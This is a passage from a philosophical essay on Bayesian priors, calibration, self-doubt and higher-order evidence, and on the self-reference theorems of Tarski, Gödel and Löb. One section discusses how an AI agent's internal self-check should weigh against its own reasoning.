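A more orthodox Bayesian could say that the woman only needed a little caution. Suppose she had kept back a credence of 0.01 for the possibility that the coin has some other chance of landing heads, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. On that hypothesis every number of heads from 0 to 100 has the same probability, 1/101. Her credence that the coin is of some other kind would then have risen to

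(0.01 × 1/101) / (0.01 × 1/101 + 0.495 × 0.000013) ≈ 0.94,

where 0.000013 is the probability of exactly 50 heads if the chance is 0.7. The 0.2 coin contributes almost nothing. Ordinary conditionalising would have rescued her, but only because she could say how probable the results were on the extra hypothesis. A reserve for "something I haven't thought of" doesn't come with a likelihood.

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, accepts that checks are important but thinks they should lead to a larger model, which the statistician then evaluates by Bayesian methods. He worries that the result of a check depends too much on which feature of the data she chooses. He generated points along a slight curve, with a few far from it, and fitted a straight line to them. A measure of curvature he devised gave a probability of 0.116, which wouldn't normally count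 against the line. When he added a curvature term to the model, its estimate was clearly above zero.

He then tried to discredit the kind of model that had generated the points. He fitted it, looked for an odd pattern in the residuals, and invented a measure of that pattern. This time the probability was 0.032, low enough for many researchers to reject the model. So a determined critic can find fault even with a correct model if she chooses what to measure after seeing the data.

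Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013) take a middle position in *The humble Bayesian*. Like Gelman and Shalizi, they dislike the idea that probabilities of hypotheses are all a statistician needs, but they keep confirmation theory as the central method. Their humble Bayesian calculates those probabilities and then asks whether her model is good enough for her to learn anything about the world from them.

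In a comment on his blog post *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics (with all the discussions!)*, Gelman (2013) grants that checking a model might be seen as an approximation to Bayesian inference, though he says that isn't what he is doing. One of his reasons is that the probability of a whole model can depend on details that hardly affect the estimates made within it. Suppose a statistician has plenty of data about some quantity and makes her very vague prior for it ten times wider. Her estimate will barely move, but the probability of the data under the model will fall to about a tenth of its previous value, and so will the model's odds relative to its rivals.

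Kruschke's advice improves on merely rejecting a model, because a larger model can show what was wrong with the smaller one. But the larger model has assumptions too. Suppose the woman now allows every chance of heads from 0 to 1, and her 100 tosses were 50 heads followed by 50 tails. Her new model gives the same probability to every order of 50 heads and 50 tails, so she will conclude that the coin is roughly fair and expect the next toss to land heads about half the time. Anyone looking at the list would suspect that something happened to the coin halfway through. She can confirm the suspicion by counting the switches between heads and tails, since only two of the roughly 10²⁹ possible orders have just one switch.

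She could add hypotheses in which the chance changes, but then she would have to make assumptions about how it changes. Gelman and Shalizi say that even the most flexible models statisticians use rely on assumptions, such as the independence of certain observations, that are hard to defend except as approximations. So the regress returns, with models in place of standpoints, and again it mainly troubles someone who wants an answer that needs no further checking.

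Kruschke adds that whatever prompts a statistician to look for alternative models, the ones she considers depend on her "mental prior". A check can show that her model is wrong, but to notice the pattern and think of a better model, she relies on habits of mind that she has never written down as probabilities.

### Can reliability justify a prior?

If a reasoner can't examine everything she starts with, her prior might still be justified by its connection with the world, even if she can't demonstrate that connection. Reliabilists already say this about beliefs, and several philosophers have extended the idea to credences, including Dunn and Tang in 2016 and Pettigrew in 2021. Beddor points out that on their accounts a person's credences can be fully justified even if they break the laws of probability. He tries to combine reliabilism with Bayesianism instead.

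Beddor starts from a measure of accuracy. A common one, the Brier score, gives a credence *c* in a claim the score

1 − (*t* − *c*)²,

where *t* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. He then averages the score over the situations that are relevantly similar to the reasoner's own. Suppose there are two such situations, and it is raining in one of them. A credence of 0.9 in rain scores 0.99 where it is raining and 0.19 where it isn't, an average of 0.59. A credence of 0.2 averages 0.66, and a credence of 0.5 does best, with 0.75. On Beddor's view, a prior is justified only if its average is high enough, and he suggests setting the threshold at the highest score the person is able to reach on the topic.

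This handles Ira's case well. In situations much like ours, the moon isn't made of cheese and emeralds stay green, so his prior scores badly. Beddor doesn't have to decide how to divide up the possibilities before any evidence comes in, because the world determines which situations are relevantly similar.

Most of the difficulties apply to reliabilism in general. If an evil demon deceives someone whose prior is the same as ours, her prior is unreliable through no fault of her own. If a kindly demon arranges the world to suit Ira, his prior becomes reliable. Beddor mentions that a reliabilist could accept these verdicts or count only situations where conditions are normal for forming beliefs, which would exclude both kinds of demon.

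His account does little to help a reasoner find out whether her own prior is good. Like Alston's crystal-ball gazer, she learns only that it is justified if it is reliable. She can't settle the matter by using her prior to estimate its own accuracy, because on the scores Beddor allows, anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability, including Ira, expects them to be more accurate than any other particular set.

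The most reliable prior may also be one that evidence cannot correct. Beddor proves that the highest possible score goes to a prior that spreads credence evenly over the relevantly similar situations and gives 0 to all others. If those are the situations close to the reasoner's own, hers is among them and gets some credence. But if they are the normal situations and hers is abnormal, she gives the truth a credence of 0. Conditionalising can then never raise that credence, however much evidence she collects, just as the woman with the trick coin could never discover that her coin was fair.

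## Can a reasoner coherently doubt her own reliability?

A reasoner who cannot show that her prior is good may still suspect that it is bad, since she knows she has been wrong before. She could allow for this by being less confident, but then she has to estimate how often she goes wrong, and that estimate may also be wrong. Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his 1739 *Treatise*, that anyone who followed this thought consistently would end up believing nothing.

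### Hume's vanishing probability

The argument starts from mathematics, where people might expect to be safest.

1. The rules of arithmetic are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them. A mathematician trusts a new proof more each time he goes over it, and more again when his friends approve, so his confidence was never more than a probability.
2. He should therefore correct each judgement with another one, about how reliable his judgement is.
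3. He makes this further judgement with the same fallible mind, so he has to correct it too, and so on for ever.
4. Each correction takes away some of his confidence, even if it is favourable, and no finite amount of confidence can survive endless reductions.

Hume concluded that the rules of logic require "a total extinction of belief and evidence". He didn't expect this to happen to anyone, because people can no more stop judging than stop breathing. After a step or two the reasoning becomes strained, and further doubts have little effect. He took this as evidence that belief depends more on feeling and habit than on reasoning.

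He also rejected the quick reply to the sceptic that anyone who argues against reason must already accept its authority. In his view, the sceptic relies on that authority, but her argument weakens it, so confidence in reason and in the argument declines together.

The weak point is step 4. Suppose a bookkeeper goes through her firm's accounts and concludes that it made a profit. If her judgement was sound, the right credence is 0.9. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it was sound. If it wasn't, her work tells her nothing either way, and her credence in a profit should be 0.5. Altogether it should be

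0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 to get 0.72 leaves out the possibility that the bookkeeper judged badly and the firm made a profit anyway. Multiplying again for each new doubt could bring the figure arbitrarily close to 0, but a credence of 0 in a profit is certainty that there was none, rather than doubt about whether there was one.

She can also doubt the 80 per cent estimate itself. Say there is an 80 per cent chance that this estimate was sound, and that if it wasn't, her judgement of the accounts was as likely to be unsound as sound. The chance that she judged the accounts soundly is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74, and her credence in a profit falls to about 0.80. Another doubt of the same kind lowers it to 0.79, but no number of further doubts would lower it below 0.78.

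Hume's argument is stronger if the question is the exact total of a long column of numbers, because a slip will almost certainly make the total wrong. The 0.5 in the first calculation then becomes roughly 0, so multiplying gives the right answer, 0.72. But even endless further doubts reduce this only to about 0.64, because someone can misjudge her own reliability and still be reliable. With probabilities like these, belief would vanish only if a bad judgement at any level guaranteed that the judgement below it was bad too.

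Most commentators have thought the argument flawed. Antonia LoLordo defends it in *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise* by denying that it was about probabilities in the modern sense. On her reading, Hume thought of reasoning as a chain of ideas in the mind, and of a probable belief as an idea with a certain liveliness. Self-criticism makes the chain longer and more complicated. Her reading may well be closer to what Hume meant, and the bookkeeper's arithmetic doesn't refute a claim about how lively ideas are. But Hume also said that the rules of logic require the loss of belief, and the arithmetic counts against that.

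### Probabilities about probabilities

In the first calculation, the bookkeeper had a credence of 0.8 that the right figure was 0.9 and a credence of 0.2 that it was 0.5, and the result was a weighted average of the two figures. Any uncertainty about a probability can be averaged into one number this way, and that number is all she needs to evaluate a bet on whether the firm made a profit.

Savage, a subjective Bayesian, saw a reason to want more than a single layer of probabilities, because people feel surer of some of their probabilities than of others. When they discover that their credences are inconsistent, they give up the ones they are unsure of. Savage thought that using a second layer of probabilities to represent this feeling would fail, because the average over that layer would serve the same purpose as the original probability. He also feared that anyone who introduced a second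 layer would need a third to express doubts about it, and so on without end.

The worry about an endless series has the same answer here as it did for chains of reasons. Peijnenburg and Atkinson argue in *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities* (2011) that the original claim can have a definite probability even if the series never ends.

However, the average leaves out the spread of opinion behind it. A person may have a credence of 0.5 that an ordinary penny will land heads on its first toss, and the same credence for a trick penny that always lands on the same side, though nobody knows which. If both land heads, her credence in another head stays at 0.5 for the ordinary penny and jumps to 1 for the trick one. That spread makes no difference to a single bet, but it determines how much she will learn from the result.

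### The forecaster's bad record

People can check whether they are reliable by comparing their credences with what happened. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage she gives. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must expect to be well calibrated.

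Suppose she makes a forecast every day for ever and always knows how the earlier days turned out. Among these days there are infinitely many on which she says 0.9. If her credences obey the laws of probability and she conditionalises on what she sees, then

*P*(the proportion of those days on which it rains approaches 0.9) = 1,

where *P* stands for her own credences.

Each forecast is her best estimate given everything that has happened so far. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, then when she forecasts 0.9, she has a credence of 0.9 that the outcome will exceed her forecast by 0.1 and a credence of 0.1 that it will fall short by 0.9. Her expected error is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, whatever the weather has been up to then. She may make a run of errors in one direction, but she is certain that her average error will approach zero in the long run.

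The theorem depends on her seeing the results. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, point out that without such feedback a coherent person need not expect to be calibrated. For example, someone who has to write down her credences for a hundred tosses of the trick penny in advance will put 0.5 for each, though she knows that all or none of them will land heads.

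Suppose the forecaster has given rain a 0.9 chance on 1,000 days and it rained on only 700. If 0.9 had been right each time, it would have rained on about 900, give or take ten. Most people would advise her to start saying 0.7. But her next forecast already takes those days into account, because she has conditionalised on each of them. If it is still 0.9, she can't lower it without departing from the credences she started with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, however strongly a finite record suggests that a forecaster is badly calibrated, she becomes incoherent if she revises because of it. Dawid wrote of his theorem's "destructive implications" for the theory of coherence.

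A coherent forecaster can still learn from her mistakes if her prior allows for them. If she starts with some credence that her methods exaggerate the chance of rain, the dry days will raise that credence, and her forecasts will come down without any separate correction. This fails when her prior rules out the error she is making, as it did for the woman who was sure that her fair coin was one of two biased kinds.

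The theorem also does not protect her from being badly calibrated. Oakes (1985) showed that every forecasting method would fail under some possible pattern of weather. For example, it might rain on only 40 per cent of the days to which the method gives a 0.9 chance of rain. The forecaster has to give such weather a probability of 0, much as Belot's reasoners had to rule out the sequences on which they would fail. Like the convergence theorems, Dawid's result therefore establishes what she must believe about her own calibration, but gives an outsider no reason to agree.

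### Moving from 0.9 to 0.7

Some self-doubt is incoherent even before we consider the long run. Suppose a doctor is 99.5 per cent confident that her patient has an embolism, and knows exactly how confident she is. She can't coherently also think there is a 5 per cent chance that she is highly confident and wrong. Since she is sure that she is highly confident, she would have to think there is a 5 per cent chance that the patient has no embolism, but she gives this only 0.5 per cent.

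The philosophers Andy Egan and Adam Elga concluded that a doctor who gets strong evidence of her own unreliability should change her opinion about her patient and avoid regarding herself as unreliable. Sherrilyn Roush objects, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, that the doctor would then have no reason to change her opinion, because if only her former self was unreliable, her present opinion needs no correction.

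Roush proposes that people should treat their credences as readings on an instrument. A thermometer with a stable bias is still useful to anyone who knows how large the bias is. Similarly, a person can ask how often claims of a certain sort are true when she is 0.9 confident of them. The answers for all levels of confidence make up her calibration curve, which psychologists can measure. Highly confident eyewitnesses, for instance, tend to be right less often than their confidence suggests.

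Let *q* be the claim, *P* her credences, and *PR* the objective probability. If her confidence is 0.9 and claims like *q* are true 70 per cent of the time when it is, the rule says that

*P*(*q*, given that *P*(*q*) = 0.9 and *PR*(*q* when *P*(*q*) = 0.9) = 0.7) = 0.7.

She should move from 0.9 to 0.7. Roush derives this from the principle that people should match their credences to what they take the objective probabilities to be. The evidence she began with still counts, because it produced the 0.9 that she looks up on the curve. She might be right 80 per cent of the time when her confidence is 0.6, in which case the rule would require her to become more confident.

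A reasoner can coherently doubt her own reliability for a while, as long as she isn't completely certain of both her credence in a claim and her calibration curve, which shows how often she is right at each level of confidence. The laws of probability alone don't require her credence to match how often she thinks she is right. The principle that credences should follow objective probabilities does require this, so she shouldn't stay in that state.

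This deals with the forecaster's 700 wet days, but it seems to move Dawid's problem more than remove it. After the correction, 0.7 is her considered forecast. If all her credences, including those about her own curve, are coherent together, the theorem applies to her considered forecasts, and she must be certain they will be well calibrated. She can coherently doubt only her first, unaided verdict.

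She shouldn't lower her corrected 0.7 to 0.6, even if her curve also shows that she is right only 60 per cent of the time when she is 0.7 confident. That part of the curve describes occasions when she reached 0.7 by unaided judgement, and this time she reached it by consulting her record. To find out whether her corrected figures are accurate, she would have to keep a separate record of them.

She might also wonder whether she has read the record properly. Say there is a 10 per cent chance that it concerns a different sort of question, and that in this case her original 0.9 was right. Her credence should then be

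0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Here a doubt about a doubt has restored some of her confidence, which Hume thought could never happen. The series of possible corrections has no natural end, but she needs evidence for each one. When her records run out, she will be relying on a judgement she hasn't checked.

Good calibration is also a modest achievement. If it rains on 30 per cent of days in a town, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning will be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

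### The pilot short of oxygen

A single fact can cast doubt on how someone has just been thinking, and people come across such facts more often than they have a thousand past cases to consult. Philosophers call such a fact higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well one has judged one's other evidence.

A standard example is a pilot who works out in flight that she has enough fuel to reach an airport fifty miles beyond her destination. Then she notices that she is at 10,500 feet, where a shortage of oxygen can impair a person's judgement, usually without her noticing. Her altitude is evidence that she may have got the sum wrong but, unlike the sight of fuel leaking from a tank, it is not evidence about the fuel itself. A colleague on the ground who did the same sum from the same readings would have no reason to doubt his answer.

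Suppose that, as it happens, she is getting enough oxygen and her sum is right. Philosophers disagree about what she should believe.

Many say that she should lower her confidence. Passengers would surely want this, but she then loses a well-supported belief because of a misleading warning. Lowering her confidence can also seem to treat good and bad reasoning alike. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz imagine Anton and Ana, who draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Anton has reasoned well and Ana badly, and both then learn that people in their condition are right only 60 per cent of the time. If each settles on a credence of 0.6 in their own conclusion, Ana seems to be as rational as Anton.

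Sliwa and Horowitz therefore propose that both should have a credence of 0.6 in whichever conclusion the evidence really favours. Roush replies that Ana can't do this, since she is mistaken about which one that is. This is a good reply if the rule is meant as advice, but it is weaker if the rule is a standard for someone else, who knows what the evidence supports, to judge how well the two of them did.

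On a second view, the pilot should believe what her original evidence supports. Titelbaum argues that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. If the readings support her conclusion, she should keep it and reject the suggestion that she isn't entitled to it. This gives the right answer about the fuel, but a pilot who really was short of oxygen would feel just as sure of her calculation, so she would follow the same advice and might crash.

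On the remaining view, the pilot may be justified in believing both that there is enough fuel and that she has no good grounds for thinking so. The readings support the first belief, and the altimeter supports the second. This view follows naturally from the fact that evidence about oneself can mislead like any other evidence. But the pilot would then have to think, "There is enough fuel, though my evidence doesn't show it." Philosophers use the term "epistemic akrasia" for believing something while judging that one isn't justified in believing it.

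Horowitz asks how such a pilot could explain her own success. She would have to say she was lucky to reach a true conclusion without good grounds. She might even reason that, since there is enough fuel, the altimeter's warning was misleading. If she did this often enough, she could build an impressive record of ignoring false alarms, which would be another case of bootstrapping.

The case for lowering her confidence seems strongest while she has no other evidence, but she may be able to get some. A finger clip can measure her blood oxygen, and she can ask the colleague on the ground to do the sum. Either would help to show, without relying on her own calculation, whether the warning was misleading.

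### A check that is right 920 times in 1,000

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who argues that a belief can be rational even when the believer has reason to think it isn't, agrees that a pilot who ignores the altimeter is doing something wrong. The pilot has a habit of keeping her conclusions whatever the warnings, and since the warnings are usually right, she would do better with a habit of giving up her conclusions when warned. She would do best to give them up only when the warning is accurate, but Lasonen-Aarnio thinks people can't normally do this, because they would have to respond to a mistake they hadn't noticed.

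In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues that an artificial agent might coherently doubt its own reliability. In his example, an agent examines some software and correctly infers that it has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator then warns, without finding any error, that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The agent's self-check, the part that assesses its own reasoning, accepts the warning. Many designers would have the agent withdraw any conclusion that its self-check rejects. Agolli objects that the process that decides which conclusions to keep may use a signal of sound reasoning that the self-check can't access.

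He illustrates this with 1,000 invented cases in which an agent has received such a warning. The warning is right in 900 of them, where the agent's reasoning was defective, and wrong in the other 100, where it was sound. The agent keeps a conclusion only if the internal signal is present, which happens in 95 per cent of the sound cases and 5 per cent of the defective ones. The self-check relies on different information, such as the result of a fallible test of the disputed step.

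| What happens to the conclusion | Reasoning was sound | Reasoning was defective |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps it, self-check approves | 38 | 1 |
| Agent keeps it, self-check rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Agent drops it, self-check approves | 2 | 19 |
| Agent drops it, self-check rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-check is right in 920 cases, approving 40 sound conclusions and rejecting 880 defective ones. But if it can overrule the agent, it changes the outcome only for the 101 conclusions that the agent would keep and the self-check rejects, and it is wrong about 57 of these. If keeping a sound conclusion earns one point and keeping a defective one loses one, the agent scores 95 − 45 = 50 by following its signal, and 38 − 1 = 37 if the self-check overrules it.

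Most of the self-check's successes are among the 836 defective conclusions that the agent had already dropped. They make its overall record look excellent, but they don't show that anyone should defer to it in a dispute. For that, a check has to be reliable in the cases where it disagrees with what it is checking. The same is true of a spelling checker. Suppose one flags 20 words in a long essay about birds, and 15 of them are correctly spelled names of rare species. It may be right about 99 per cent of the words in the essay, but a writer who accepted all its changes would still make the essay worse.

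The result depends on the agent having a good signal. Without one, it could only keep every conclusion, which scores 100 − 900 = −800, or give them all up, which scores 0, so deferring to the warnings would be much better. Agolli also describes an auditing program that wrongly concludes that a firm paid an invoice twice, and keeps this conclusion even though its self-check has correctly found it unsupported. From the inside, the two agents are in the same state of conflict, so no one can tell from the conflict alone which side to correct. Training an agent until its conclusions and self-assessments agree might only make its self-check approve everything.

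The self-check's objections are still useful. Among the conclusions that the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 disputed ones are defective, but only 1 of the 39 that the self-check approves. Suppose that reporting a sound conclusion likewise earns a point and reporting a defective one loses a point, and that a thorough investigation deducts 0.2 points and always finds the truth. Reporting the disputed conclusions unchecked would earn 57 − 44 = 13 points, while investigating them first would earn 57 − 0.2 × 101 = 36.8. Investigating the approved conclusions would lower the score. So the agent does best to keep the disputed conclusions for now and investigate them before reporting them.

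It is unclear whether any existing system works like this. Agolli cites a study by Orgad and colleagues in which a classifier that read a language model's internal states detected the model's errors better than the model did when asked, scoring 0.85 against 0.74 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. But the study measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound, and it didn't test what a model does after a credible warning.

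The pilot's case raises the same question about people. In a low-pressure chamber, instructors could give her fuel problems, tell her each time that she was probably impaired, and note which answers she refused to change. If most of those answers were right, she would have some reason to trust an answer she refused to change at 10,500 feet. The accuracy of the warnings over all the problems wouldn't show whether she should, because it would include the many times she changed her answer.

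## What do the theorems about self-reference show?

Mathematicians seem worse off than the pilot, who could check her reasoning with a finger clip, because the only way to check a method of proof conclusively is with another proof. In the 1930s logicians worked out precisely how far such a check can go. Their theorems are much narrower than the claim people sometimes use them to support, that no system of thought can evaluate itself.

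The theorems are about formal systems, which have a precisely defined language, axioms, and rules for deriving further sentences from them. A system is effectively axiomatised if a computer could check whether any given sentence is an axiom. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe how to add and multiply whole numbers and allow proofs by mathematical induction.

In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel showed that sentences of arithmetic, which are about numbers, can also be about sentences. He gave every sentence and every proof a code number, so the claim that a particular sentence has a proof becomes a claim about numbers, as definite as "17 is prime". The diagonal lemma, which Carnap seems to have been the first to state in general, uses these codes. For any property that the language can express, it provides a sentence *D* such that the system proves "*D* if and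 only if *D*'s code number has the property".

### Tarski's theorem and the hierarchy of languages

Tarski thought a good definition of truth should imply every sentence of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white".

*Let F be a consistent formal system with classical logic and enough arithmetic. Its language contains no formula Tr such that, for every sentence A of that language, F proves "Tr(A) if and only if A".*

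Here *Tr*(*A*) applies the formula to the code number of *A*. The proof is a version of the ancient paradox of the liar.

1. Suppose there were such a formula.
2. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence *L* for which *F* proves "*L* if and only if not *Tr*(*L*)".
3. By assumption, *F* also proves "*Tr*(*L*) if and only if *L*".
4. So *F* proves "*L* if and only if not *L*", which makes it inconsistent.

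Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, saw two ways to avoid the liar paradox. Logicians could change the laws of logic or stop using languages that contain their own word for "true". He chose the second. A logician then defines truth for one language, the object language, in a richer one, the metalanguage. Defining truth for the metalanguage requires a still richer language, and so on.

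The hierarchy of metalanguages is a series of definitions, and nobody has to finish it before finding anything out, though it closely resembles the regress of perspectives and Quine's series of background languages. Someone who doubts that snow is white will have the same doubt about whether "Snow is white" is true. Moving up to the metalanguage gives her no new evidence about snow, so she misses none by staying in the object language.

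Still, English has only one word "true", and speakers don't attach a level to it. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, uses the Watergate scandal to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose John Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. In Tarski's hierarchy, each would have to speak at a higher level than the other. Yet we can often tell who is right. If Dean has said one true thing about Watergate, Nixon's claim is false, and if everything else Nixon has said about it is false too, Dean's claim is true.

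Kripke showed how a single language could contain its own truth predicate if some sentences are neither true nor false.

1. Begin with the word "true" undefined for every sentence.
2. Evaluate the sentences that don't depend on it, such as "Snow is white".
3. Let "true" apply to the sentences that came out true, and let "not true" apply to those that came out false. This settles further sentences, such as "'Snow is white' is true".
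4. Repeat, through infinitely many rounds if necessary, until a round settles nothing new.

At that stage "true" applies to exactly the true sentences of the language, including many that contain the word "true". The liar sentence never receives a truth value. Tarski's theorem still stands, because it assumes classical logic, in which every sentence is either true or false.

Kripke's method has a limitation, which he pointed out himself. Anyone who follows the construction can see that the liar sentence isn't true, but they can't say so in the language, because "The liar sentence is not true" has no truth value there either. They need a metalanguage to say it, so Kripke admitted that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" had not gone away.

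### Gödel's second theorem

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is about whether a system can prove its own consistency.

*Let F be a consistent, effectively axiomatised formal system with enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs. Then F does not prove Con(F), the sentence stating that F contains no proof of 0 = 1.*

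The idea of the proof is this.

1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence *G* for which *F* proves "*G* if and only if *G* has no proof in *F*".
2. Suppose *F* proved *G*. Checking a proof is only a calculation, so *F* would also prove that *G* has a proof. It would then prove "not *G*", and be inconsistent.
3. So if *F* is consistent, *G* has no proof in *F*.
4. The reasoning in steps 2 and 3 is elementary enough to carry out inside *F*. So *F* proves "if *Con*(*F*), then *G*".
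5. If *F* also proved *Con*(*F*), it would prove *G*, and step 3 rules this out.

The theorem depends on expressing consistency in a natural way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the logician J. Barkley Rosser defined proof so that a proof of a statement counts only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code number. *F* can prove that it is "consistent" in this sense, but only because the definition excludes one of any two conflicting proofs, and Roxanne's perfect record for her petrol gauge was worthless for a similar reason.

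An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that states its own consistency. A proof of *Con*(*F*) in *F* would therefore give mathematicians no reassurance, so they lose none when Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof for consistent systems. Such a proof would in fact be alarming, because among systems that meet the theorem's other conditions, only the inconsistent ones prove their own consistency.

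The theorem did end a more reasonable hope, held by the German mathematician David Hilbert, of proving powerful mathematical theories consistent using only simple methods that nobody doubted. If those methods are already part of the theory, such a proof is impossible, because the theory would then prove its own consistency.

Mathematicians can still prove one theory consistent by working in another. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent by using an extended form of induction that Peano arithmetic can't justify. Someone who doubts arithmetic may ask why she should trust that principle, which starts the regress again. But she may find the principle more evident than some of what it supports. The proof then gives her a useful check on arithmetic, though one that could be wrong in different ways.

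Even a guarantee that a theory is consistent wouldn't show that its axioms are true. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove that it is, so adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" gives a theory that is consistent but has a false axiom.

### Löb's theorem

A person who relies on a system normally assumes that whatever it proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem showing how much of this assumption the system itself can prove.

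*Let F be an effectively axiomatised formal system with enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs. For any sentence p, F proves "if p is provable in F, then p" only if F proves p.*

It follows from Gödel's theorem.

1. Suppose *F* proves "if *p* is provable in *F*, then *p*", but does not prove *p*.
2. Add "not *p*" to *F* as an axiom. The new system is consistent, because otherwise *F* would have proved *p*.
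3. The new system proves "*p* is not provable in *F*", by combining its new axiom with the sentence in step 1.
4. But if *p* is not provable in *F*, then adding "not *p*" to *F* causes no contradiction, and the new system can prove this too. So it proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids.

Mathematicians have proved Goodstein's theorem, that certain sequences of whole numbers always eventually reach 0, but only with methods that go beyond Peano arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can't even prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem is true". Arbital's *Löb's theorem* describes this as a problem of self-trust.

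The result resembles Fumerton's conclusion that self-certification is harmless only where it adds nothing. Peano arithmetic can prove that a sentence is true if it is provable in Peano arithmetic, but only if it can prove the sentence anyway. A mathematician who uses Peano arithmetic isn't limited in this way, because she can believe that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, and infer that everything it proves is true. But she can't derive all of this from the axioms of Peano arithmetic.

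### Adding trust one step at a time

Someone who believes that a theory is consistent can add that belief as an axiom. Turing (1938), in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, studied what happens when someone keeps doing this. The sequence starts with Peano arithmetic, *T*₀. *T*₁ is *T*₀ plus the statement that *T*₀ is consistent, *T*₂ is *T*₁ plus the statement that *T*₁ is consistent, and so on. After all the finite stages, the next theory combines all of their axioms, and the process continues from there.

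Turing showed that if every whole number has some property a computer can check, such as not being a counterexample to a certain conjecture, then some series of this kind proves this at the very next stage after the first infinite collection. The American logician Solomon Feferman later strengthened the step. Instead of consistency, he added the principle that whenever a theory proves that a particular number has a property, the number does have it. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) explains that every true sentence of arithmetic is provable somewhere in a series built this way.

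Anyone who extends the series past the finite stages needs a program that specifies which theories to collect, and Turing's proof depends on how that program is chosen. The result therefore only seems to give mathematicians everything that Gödel's theorems had ruled out.

1. A program examines the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. As long as each has the property, it puts the next ordinary stage into a collection *U*.
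2. Let *V* be *U* plus the statement that *U* is consistent. If the program ever finds a number without the property, it puts *V* itself into *U*.
3. In *V*, one can argue as follows. If there were an exception, *U* would contain *V* and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, *U* would be inconsistent. But *U* is consistent, so there is no exception.

The argument is valid, but it is useless to someone who doesn't yet know whether there is an exception. If there is one, *V* is inconsistent and proves every statement. To have a reason to trust *V*, she must know that the program lists only ordinary stages, which is what she was trying to find out. In *Progressions of theories*, an exchange on a mailing list for logicians, one contributor makes the general point that a theory in such a series formalises part of our knowledge if we know that its program describes a genuine sequence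 of stages.

The early steps are different, because anyone with good reason to accept Peano arithmetic also has good reason to think it consistent. She can safely add the statement that it is consistent, but doing so makes explicit something she already believed and gives her no independent evidence for arithmetic.

### Putnam's argument about prediction

Putnam used diagonal reasoning to show that learning from experience also has limits. He was attacking Carnap's attempt to define how strongly any body of evidence supports any hypothesis. Suppose a computer program sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and gives a probability that the next digit will be 1. We can build a sequence that the program predicts badly.

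1. Run the program on the digits so far.
2. If it gives 1 a probability of at least one half, make the next digit 0. Otherwise make it 1.
3. Go back to step 1.

The program never gives the correct digit a probability above one half, so it never learns the pattern. Yet the sequence has a pattern, since a second program can produce it by running the first and outputting the opposite of its prediction. We could build the second program into an improved predictor, but the same construction would give a new sequence that defeats that predictor too.

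So no computable method of prediction can learn every computable sequence. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg 2018) discusses the most famous attempt to avoid this conclusion, by Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin. Roughly, Solomonoff's predictor averages the predictions of all computable methods, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. It learns every computable sequence, but computers can only approximate its predictions, and *Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* points out that different approximations don't always converge with one another. Someone who wants a universal prior therefore has to give up either guaranteed convergence or a method she could use.

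The limitation is real but narrower than it sounds, because Putnam's sequence is tailored to one predictor and another predictor may learn it easily. A person who compares the records of several methods can notice when one keeps failing. But if a computer could follow her whole procedure, Putnam's argument applies to that procedure too.

### Trust without certainty

Tarski and Löb studied truth and proof, which do not allow for degrees of confidence. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues asked whether a system could describe its own credences instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was studying how an AI system might reason about itself, announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), calling it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

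The loophole is a slight lack of precision. Their condition is that if the system's credence in a sentence lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the system is certain that its credence lies in that range. Suppose a sentence *S* is true if and only if the system's credence in *S* is below 0.5. If that credence were 0.3, the system would be certain that it was below 0.5, and therefore certain of *S*, so its credence would be 1. If it were 0.7, the system would be certain that *S* was false, so its credence would be 0. The only stable value is exactly 0.5. The system can be certain that its credence lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but it remains undecided about whether that credence is below 0.5.

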